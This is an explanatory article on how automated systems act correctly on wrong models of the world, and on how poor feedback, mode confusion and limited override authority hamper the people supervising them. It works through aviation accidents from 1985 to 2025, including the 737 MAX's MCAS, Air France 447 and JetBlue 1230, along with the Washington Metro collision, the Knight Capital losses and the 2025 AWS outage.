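Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the MH-96 did on the X-15. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and an improved version of the heater adjusts its power to keep the room at exactly 20 °C, up to a limit of 3,000 watts. At first it needs 1,500 watts. The insulation then deteriorates, so the heater needs another 30 watts each day. The thermometer reads 20 °C for 50 days, until the heater reaches its limit and the room begins to cool. A power meter would have shown the trend within the first few days.

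The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought this lack of feedback was the main problem with automation. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, uses the example of a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet (9,600 metres) before the crew regained control.

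In another case, which a pilot reported in 1987, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While the second officer was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the growing imbalance, which by then was about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms).

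Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he had to keep correcting more and wondered why. The autopilot made the same corrections, and even moved the same wheel, but nothing drew the crew's attention to them. Norman argued that designers treated such feedback as secondary because an autopilot can do its job without providing it. He thought the automation of the time was at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over routine control but not to handle every abnormality or keep people properly informed. He wanted designers to make it either simpler or more capable. He did not want to abandon it, and noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

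The comparison with a first officer assumes that a human colleague would speak up, but Norman's own third case shows that people can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. He had often ignored the first officer's callouts, so his silence did not seem unusual. United Airlines had earlier tested crews in a simulator by having captains pretend to be incapacitated during the approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. Norman reasonably uses these results to argue that silence is dangerous with or without automation.

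Displaying the information somewhere is not enough either. In the fuel-leak case, the turned control wheel was in plain view. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer, who had read the original report, again failed to notice the wheel.

A programmer could easily add a warning for a control wheel that turns too far, but the next problem might involve a different part of the aircraft. Norman admits that nobody knew how to solve the general case. An alarm for every variable would not work, since crews already struggled with too many unreliable alarms. A program that could recognise any important discrepancy would need to understand what each control setting implied for the rest of the aircraft, which is close to what McCarthy found missing from MYCIN.

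Newer airliners also flew with a crew of two instead of three, which removed one of the people who might notice a problem. The second officer who spotted the fuel discrepancy had belonged to a crew of three. Woods later described a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use each improvement to demand more or faster work from the same people. He cites a review of military equipment in the Gulf War, which found that devices meant to reduce the burden on operators had almost always led commanders to ask more of them.

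### Mode awareness and automation surprises

Pilots can also misunderstand what they have asked the automation to do. An autopilot has several modes, and the same control may have a different effect in each. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in the mode for descent rate, where the same two digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. At approach speed, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have produced a descent of only about 800 feet a minute.

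If that explanation is right, the accident resembles the heater whose owner typed 50 while thinking in Fahrenheit. The autopilot pursued a goal that nobody wanted, and the wrong model was the crew's model of the autopilot. Such cases therefore differ from strict literal-mindedness, although the same poor displays make both harder to detect.

Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. This became harder as designers let the automation change modes without a direct instruction, for instance on reaching a set altitude. In 1989, Earl Wiener summed up pilots' difficulties in the questions they asked about their automation, such as what it was doing and what it would do next. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain.

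Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises through the 1990s, beginning with flight management systems, the computers that store a route and guide the aircraft along it. In a 1992 article they combined pilots' accounts of surprises with observations of crews learning to use such a system. They drew on both to design a simulated flight with situations that tested whether 20 experienced Boeing 737-300 pilots understood the system and could keep track of what it was doing. They published the results in 1994.

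The pilots could operate the system in ordinary conditions, but the unusual situations exposed gaps in their understanding. In one situation, they were ordered to abandon the take-off at low speed. A pilot who pulls back the thrust levers at that stage also has to disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Many of the pilots did not disconnect it, a step they would never have needed to know about on a normal take-off.

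Sarter and Woods then studied the A320, whose automation was more autonomous and powerful. They surveyed 167 A320 pilots for a 1997 article and tested 18 in a full-mission simulator for a 2000 article. Pilots still encountered surprises. The simulator study also suggested that they now had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. With older equipment, a typical mistake was to give a wrong instruction, and pilots had some chance of connecting the result with what they had just done. When the automation changes its own behaviour, pilots may have no recent action of their own to connect with the change.

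*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* reviews this research and concludes that the difficulties are more than a series of individual glitches. It finds similar patterns in the way physicians use automated devices. The studies show that experienced pilots had trouble in similar places on different aircraft, which carelessness by a few individuals would not easily explain. They cannot show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights, because the surveys rely on what pilots remember and the simulated flights concentrated on known trouble spots.

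### The rival explanation: individual attention

Accident investigators often attributed the same events to the crew's inattention. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the China Airlines dive was the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The board's account shows that the crew knew the engine had lost power and were trying to restart it, contrary to the impression Norman's summary gives. However, they did not notice in time how much control the autopilot was applying to hold the wings level.

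Experiments support the view that attention affects how well people monitor automation. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults the system missed, and they caught far fewer when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied from one period to the next. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults in either case. So they could see the faults, but stopped looking for them when they were busy and the automation seemed dependable.

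Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later recorded where 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots looked while flying a simulator. They reported in 2007 that the pilots watched basic flight data much more than the mode displays and often failed to notice automatic mode changes. In other cases the pilots looked at a mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

In the 1993 experiment, the experimenters could produce inattention by changing the reliability of the automation and the number of tasks, with no change in the kind of people taking part. The results can therefore be read as more than a call for disciplined pilots and better training in monitoring. An airline that gives its pilots dependable automation and several other things to do creates similar conditions, and it can predict that some of them will miss a rare failure, though not which ones.

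In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe mode error as designer error. They argue that blaming an accident on someone's error is a social and psychological process rather than an objective technical finding. Describing mode error this way mostly shifts the blame from pilots to designers and does little to settle who is at fault. In a parable in the book's foreword, the designers reply that they followed the rules of their profession and did not know what the consequences would be.

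Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, give a simpler reason to look beyond the individual for the causes of error. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because their observations did not match. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later studied such disagreements and found systematic causes of imprecise observation, which dismissing one assistant could not remove.

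Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two models of surprise. The first compares what an individual perceived and understood with a standard for what they should have perceived and understood. The second describes how a crew made sense of the situation together, given their equipment, training and documents. In 2017 Robert de Boer and Dekker surveyed airline pilots about surprises and reported that the pilots' answers fitted the second model well. Dekker is a leading advocate of that model, so the result would be stronger coming from a researcher who favoured the first.

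The two explanations can both be true of the same accident. The China Airlines captain failed to watch his instruments, and the autopilot masked how close it was to its limit. But the explanations lead to different remedies. Telling pilots to pay attention leaves the next crew with the same display, whereas a warning that the autopilot is near its limit would help both attentive and distracted crews.

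### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The brakes of the Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw came on late because the aircraft, though on the runway, did not yet meet its software's conditions for being on the ground. The pilots knew that they had landed but could not override the software, so neither poor feedback nor inattention explains the delay.

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that destroy lift, and reverse thrust directs engine power forward. Both help an aircraft to stop but are extremely dangerous in flight, so the A320's designers allowed them to operate only when sensors on the landing gear indicated a landing. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

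| Device | Condition on the A320 in 1993 | Delay at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h) | About 9 seconds |
| Reverse thrust | At least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg | About 9 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels turning fast enough | About 13 seconds |

An earlier crew had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, near the airport, so the Lufthansa pilots followed their manual and approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also lowered the right wing slightly to counter a crosswind. By the time they landed, the crosswind had become a tailwind, which increased their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched down 770 metres beyond the start of the runway, but the left leg did not carry enough weight to meet the software's threshold until the aircraft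 reached 1,525 metres. The spoilers could also have deployed if the wheels had spun up, but the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

The load condition was also partly circular, because the spoilers transfer weight from the wings to the wheels but could not deploy until the wheels carried enough weight. At high speed the wings still carry most of it. Suppose a 60-ton aircraft touches down while its wings carry 85 per cent of its weight. The wheels then carry 9 tons, or 4.5 tons on each side if the aircraft is level, which is too little to release the spoilers. This landing would meet the later threshold of 2 tons per side, but a tilted landing with 8 tons on the right leg and 1 ton on the left would not.

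The aircraft travelled 755 metres during the nine-second delay, at an average of 84 metres a second. It had 1,275 metres of runway left and ran off the end at about 37 metres a second, which implies an average deceleration of roughly 2.2 metres per second squared. With the same deceleration from the first touchdown, it would have stopped some 400 metres before the end. This estimate ignores changes in braking, but it suggests that the aircraft would not have overrun without the delay. It hit an embankment just past the runway and caught fire.

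The Polish commission that investigated the accident attributed it to the crew's decisions and actions after they learned of the wind shear. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes and that the manual had included too little information about the longer landing distance. The pilots could have abandoned the landing. Their wind information was outdated, so both they and the software had a wrong model of the situation. The pilots could have corrected theirs with a new wind report, but the software had no other way to establish that the aircraft had landed.

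Better displays would have done little for this crew in the nine seconds available. A message that the left leg was carrying too little weight might have prompted them to lower the left wing, if they had known the rule and had time to read the message. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have let pilots deploy reverse thrust in the air by mistake.

### Leveson's process model

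Leveson's theory of accidents, published in a 2004 article and later in a book, covers both the pilots and the software. She calls a controller's world model its process model. It has to include the current state of the process, the ways that state can change and the relationships that should hold among its variables. In her account, many accidents happen when the process model no longer matches the process, so the controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one.

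A person who supervises automation needs a model of both the automation and the process it controls. The Strasbourg crash probably happened because the crew were wrong about which mode the autopilot was in. At Warsaw, a single variable in the software wrongly indicated that the aircraft was still in the air after it had landed. The pilots knew it had landed but were wrong about the wind. Leveson's framework treats all these mistakes as errors in a model and focuses on the feedback that should have kept each model up to date.

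After an accident, an investigator can almost always find somebody or something whose model was wrong, so identifying a wrong model explains little by itself. The idea is more useful before an accident. In Leveson's method, engineers ask when each command would be dangerous to give, to withhold, to give too early or too late, or to stop too soon or continue too long. For reverse thrust, the two hazards are deployment in flight and failure to deploy after landing. The A320's conditions for deployment guarded strongly against the first at the expense of protection against the second. An engineer who had listed both would still have had to imagine a fast, tilted landing on a wet runway to see how the second could occur.

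### How Wiener's phrase acquired its present meaning

By 2002 Woods had two decades of such cases to draw on. His short paper of that year proposes four families of laws about how people work with technology. It adds a fifth element, Norbert's Contrast between literal-minded artificial agents and context-sensitive people, which he credits to Norbert Wiener's 1950 book. He also rejects what he calls the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can replace a person in a task while everything else stays the same.

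The contrast is not absolute, because Woods writes that people and computers start from opposite points and tend to fall back to them without continued outside effort. Engineers can therefore make a machine more sensitive to context, for example by adding sensors and checks, but they have to keep working at it as conditions change. The A320 fits this account, since its landing condition suited most landings until one occurred that the designers had not provided for. Woods's claim also implies that people can be made literal-minded, although Woods does not develop the point.

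In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (2004), Woods, Tittle and colleagues applied the idea to robots. They describe automata as "brittle as literal minded agents" and argue that developers underestimate how much the machines will need to coordinate with people. In 2006 Woods and Erik Hollnagel published *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering*, in which they treat people and machines as a single system and assess how well they work together. Dekker and Woods later cited chapters 10 and 11 of the book for the description of a machine whose actions are right for its model but wrong for the world.

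Norbert Wiener's text supports only part of this. He insisted that people remain responsible for what they delegate, which one of Woods's families of laws also covers. But he mainly used the phrase "literal-minded" to warn about badly worded wishes, like those in "The Monkey's Paw". The definition in terms of a wrong model comes from Woods and his colleagues, who had seen examples of it in cockpits and control rooms.

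The change matters because the two meanings call for different remedies. Wiener's advice to examine a machine's purpose before switching it on addresses the danger of a badly worded wish. It would not have revealed the problem at Warsaw, where everyone agreed on the purpose. The A320 needed either better information about whether it had landed or a person with the authority to correct it.

Woods also added the comparison with people, to which Wiener would probably have objected. In the paragraph after his remark about literal-minded machines, Wiener extends the warning to organisations that use human beings as "cogs and levers and rods". He includes bureaus, armies and corporations, and thinks a monkey's paw of flesh and blood is as deadly as one of steel. In his view, a clerk who may only follow the rules is part of a machine, however well the clerk understands the case. In *The ironies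 of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) similarly complain that their own field widely treats people as components of work systems.

The evidence on supervisors fits Wiener's version better than a simple contrast between people and machines. Pilots and operators can use information that the automation lacks, but they need practice, time and the authority to act on it. In the study by Roth, Bennett and Woods, technicians who only followed the expert system's instructions missed much the same things as the system did. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in control rooms, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

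## Accidents and outages under powerful automation, 2008 to 2025

In several accidents and outages since 2008, the people supervising the automation had too little time or authority to correct it. The official reports are usually detailed enough to establish what data the machine had, how it interpreted them, what it did next and which check was missing or failed. Some of the best-known cases only partly fit the definition of literal-minded automation.

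### False readings that passed as valid

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet (11,300 metres) near the coast of Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people without seat belts against the ceiling. It dropped again, less violently, within three minutes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

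One of the three units that supply data to the flight control computers had begun to send short bursts of wrong values marked as valid. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the wrong values were about 50 degrees, apparently because the unit was sending altitude figures labeled as angle of attack.

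The computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally averaged two of the three readings. If either strayed too far from the middle value of the three, they kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the current readings. If a reading stayed wrong for a full second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. The filter could therefore handle a single spike or a lasting error, but on this flight a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged 50 and 2 degrees, treated the result of about 26 degrees as a real angle of attack, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

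The designers had not considered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Taking the middle of the three values would have removed the spikes, because the middle value of 50, 2 and 2 is 2. Airbus later changed the filter.

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 feet (590 metres) when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio waves reflected from the ground, gave a height of −8 feet and marked the figure as valid. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used only this altimeter, so it started its routine for the last moments before touchdown and cut the engines to idle. Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the other altimeter, raised the nose to stay on the approach path, and the aircraft slowed.

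According to the Dutch Safety Board, the speed had fallen from 144 to 107 knots when the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet. The first officer began to push the throttles forward, but the captain took over before they were fully open, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. The engines did not get the command for full power until nine seconds after the warning. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

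This accident fits the definition closely. Idle power is right for an aircraft about to touch down, and the correct height was available on board, but the autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters. The pilots could have noticed the falling speed and the word "RETARD" on their displays, but they had joined the approach path from above and needed to slow down, so at first the mistaken switch to idle had the effect they expected. Boeing and the airline both knew that these altimeters sometimes gave false readings, but neither had treated the fault as a danger to the aircraft.

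### An undetected train and an uncounted order

The Washington Metro's automatic train control sends a signal through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the signal, so the system treats a section as empty when the receiver picks up the signal. This protects against ordinary faults, because a broken wire or a failed transmitter also stops the signal and makes the section look occupied.

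On 22 June 2009 a train stopped in a section of track near Fort Totten station. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that the section's electronics had begun to oscillate, producing a stray signal that resembled the real one and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The system registered the section as empty and gave the next train a speed command of 55 miles an hour (89 km/h). That train's operator braked when she saw the stopped train, but hit it at about 44 miles an hour. She and eight passengers died.

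The design depended on only an empty section being able to produce the signal. The Metro already knew of this danger, unlike the unrecognised dangers against which Wiener had doubted that failsafe devices help. After a similar fault in 2005, operators had narrowly prevented two collisions, and the Metro had developed a better test for its track circuits. The NTSB named the Metro's failure to use that test throughout the system as part of the probable cause.

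The track section had been failing to detect trains since workers replaced a component five days earlier. Most trains had enough speed to roll through it and be detected again in the next section, but the one that stopped there was running slowly under manual control. Trains cannot disappear and reappear, so the control centre's data contained a clear sign of trouble. But its computers produced thousands of track-circuit alarms a week, and staff had learned to disregard them. Three weeks after the accident, the NTSB recommended that the Metro check the data in real time for trains that disappeared. The oscillating circuit was faulty, but the controls that relied on it worked as designed, so the accident involved a wrong model as well as a broken part.

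On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new order-routing software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. A flag on some customers' orders activated a new function on those seven servers, but on the eighth it activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

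Power Peg split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until the original was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, so Power Peg no longer received the count. It therefore treated every order as unfilled and kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. The firm had not set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. Once the losses began, staff could change the system but couldn't tell which part was at fault. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those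 servers too.

Knight's case fits the definition less well than the train collision does, because it began with an incomplete installation and the missing count was a programming fault that a test of the old code would have revealed. It does fit in that the router could not compare its record of unfilled orders with the shares Knight actually held.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

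The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings add lift near the front, so the control column becomes lighter to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, when certification rules require it to become heavier. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

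The first version of MCAS activated only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack and the strong acceleration of a tight turn, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, where an aircraft can approach a stall without that acceleration. Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and, because the tail has less effect at low speed, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a false angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

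On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The right sensor was correct, but MCAS used only the left one, so it responded to a normal climb as if the aircraft were close to a stall. It tilted the tail to push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but five seconds after they released the switches it started again and could move the tail another 2.5 degrees. Its designers assumed that pilots would move the tail all the way back each time. If the pilots reversed only 1 degree of each 2.5-degree movement, after three rounds the tail would be 4.5 degrees further nose-down, close to the limit of its travel.

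Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who pressed them more briefly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, turned the trim wheel by hand and completed the flight. Their flight is good evidence that a crew could survive the fault, though a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them. The crew left much of what had happened out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know how they had solved the problem.

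Neither crew had heard of MCAS. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual because it expected MCAS to operate rarely and thought the existing checklist for a runaway trim motor would cover a malfunction. In its safety analysis, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation in normal flight within seconds, so it classed the hazard as "major", a category that does not require a second sensor.

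In September 2019 the NTSB pointed out that the simulator tests behind that assumption had moved the tail without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to notice the moving tail amid these warnings. Boeing's tests had the weakness Smith described in 1985, because they rested on the assumption that the tail would move without any other warnings.

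A message that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. According to *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, it did not work on 80 per cent of the fleet.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the tail move repeatedly, and directed them to the checklist for cutting off the trim motor. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor showed about 15. The crew cut off the motor, but by then MCAS had tilted the tail so far, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on and made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later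 MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

Dekker and Woods add "difficult to direct" to the words "strong" and "silent", meaning that pilots could not easily make the automation do something else. The Ethiopian flight is their clearest example, because the switch that restored the crew's electric trim also reactivated MCAS. They call the design for supervising MCAS "virtually non-existent", which is fair for an automatic function that pilots did not know about and no display identified. They overstate how fast MCAS moved the tail when they say pilots could not counter it with the trim switches, since the Lion Air captain did that for several minutes.

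Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, focused on MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that it neglected the crew's actions. They pointed especially to the crew's leaving the engines at take-off power, which let the speed build up until the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The NTSB held that correct handling would have saved the aircraft. Even if so, the crew would have had to find the right steps within a few minutes, with the stick shaker active and unreliable speeds on the captain's display.

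People also argued publicly about whether the software was at fault. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020), written by outsiders, describes four possible flaws in how Boeing developed it. But the program seems to have followed its specification on both flights. Dekker and Woods reject the conclusion that the automation therefore did not fail, because that conclusion depends on counting only the controller as the automation, as with the heater's broken clip.

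Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020.

| | In service, 2017 to 2019 | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack input | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could restart as long as the reading stayed high | Acts once each time the angle becomes high |
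| Strength | Could build up beyond what pilots could hold with the column | Always leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |
| "Sensors disagree" message | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |
| Pilot training | No mention of MCAS before the first crash | Simulator sessions that include MCAS |

When the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, as with the heater's two sensors. But the MAX can fly without MCAS, so switching MCAS off is a safe response. A bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker and false speed warnings. European regulators let crews silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, and Boeing agreed to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data.

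### Air France 447, where the automation detected the problem

The redesigned MCAS leaves the pilots to handle the problem when its sensors disagree. The Air France Flight 447 accident had already shown how badly such a handover can go. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The ice affected all three at about the same time, a common-mode failure.

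The flight computers rejected the false speeds after comparing the three values with each other and checking for drops too sudden to be real. The autopilot and autothrottle then disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The automation did well by the definition, because it detected that its model of the world was unreliable and stopped acting on it.

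The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the sea in roughly three and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. If the crew had kept the engine power and pitch roughly the same, the aircraft would have flown on safely until the probes cleared.

The BEA's final report of 2012 explains why the handover was hard to manage. The crew received messages about the systems that had disconnected, but none that named unreliable airspeed as the cause. They had practised for that fault only at lower altitudes, and had no training in flying an airliner by hand at cruising height, where it responds much more sharply. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that the crews had kept control,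 so the disconnection does not make such an accident inevitable.

One part of the automation had a wrong model as Flight 447 fell. The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, and its software discards that angle when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, on the assumption that the sensors are useless at such speeds. This is sensible for an aircraft that is taxiing, but Flight 447 was falling at such a steep angle to the air that its probes measured less than 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was deepest. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

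The accident shows that when a machine detects that its model of the world is wrong, the people who take over need to know what it has detected and have a practised response. Otherwise, a machine that correctly hands over control can leave them worse off than one that holds its last settings for a minute.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says that the autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four to five seconds, and that the drop probably occurred while control was passing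 between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that flight data pointed to the second of these computers, which its technicians replaced.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus's instructions to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), trace the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to restore the previous version before the next flight, which took about three hours of work. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the action grounded half the world's A320-family fleet, and the withdrawn version was meant to protect against loss of control. The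 share was lower in the United States, where the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 aircraft might need the change.

The suspected mechanism is a single event upset. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a high-energy particle can flip one bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In an invented example, a computer stores an angle of 2 degrees as 00000010. If a particle flips the third digit from the left, the number becomes 00100010, or 34. A program that uses the number without checking it will respond as if the angle were 34 degrees.

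Voting between computers is the usual protection, and software can add more. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with every bit flipped. If a fault set all three copies to zero, the flipped one would decode to 255 instead of 0, and the program would detect the damage. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little of this kind of software protection, but he says this is a guess.

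The cause is still uncertain. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Passengers are suing JetBlue and Airbus, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their argument that the French notice mentions the switchover between computers but not solar radiation. Both could be involved, since radiation might have corrupted data that then prompted the switchover. Until the NTSB finishes its investigation, this is at most a possible case of literal-mindedness, because nobody can yet say that the computer acted correctly on a false number.

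The response is better documented than the cause. Airbus and the regulators acted within a month of an event in which nobody died, removing the suspect software. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA instead relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on a correction, and a second crash happened before the correction was ready. Airbus had the advantage of an earlier version that it believed to be safe, while Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS in service.

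### The Amazon Web Services outage

Ten days before the JetBlue incident, many internet services that run on Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed. AWS rents out computing and storage, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty.

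AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that maintained the entry. A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

The plan numbers here are invented for clarity. One Enactor picks up plan 100, finds plan 99 in force and starts applying its plan, but unusual delays slow it down. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applies plan 130 everywhere and starts a clean-up routine that deletes very old plans. The first Enactor then reaches the DynamoDB entry and replaces plan 130 with plan 100. The clean-up routine deletes plan 100 because it is so old, along with all the addresses. This leaves the records in a state that no Enactor can update.

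The first Enactor had checked that its plan was the newest, but this was no longer true when it applied the plan. The system lacked the safeguard of a second check at the moment of writing. Redundancy made the failure possible, because a single Enactor could not have been overtaken by another. AWS had installed three so that the work would continue if one stopped, but had not set them up to check each other's results.

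Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the entry by hand at 2:25 a.m., but related failures continued until the afternoon. One of them followed the same pattern. A monitoring program treated any server that did not respond to its tests as broken and removed it from service. New servers went into service before the network could route traffic to them, so the program repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back when a later test succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removals, and the connection errors stopped.

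The customer support site failed because it could detect only one kind of fault. Its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate customers because of them.

The outage stretches the definition because the "world" that the Enactor got wrong was a set of records maintained by other AWS software, rather than physical conditions misread by a sensor. Programmers would call the fault a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which programs finish. Still, the Enactor's information about something outside itself was outdated, and it had no way to detect this before it acted, much like the operators at Moerdijk with their old test results.

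AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS also intends to use formal verification on systems such as this one. Formal verification can check every order in which a few programs might act, including orders too rare to turn up in testing. It would find this fault only if the engineers' model allowed a very long delay between an Enactor checking a plan and applying it.

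## Machine learning and driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

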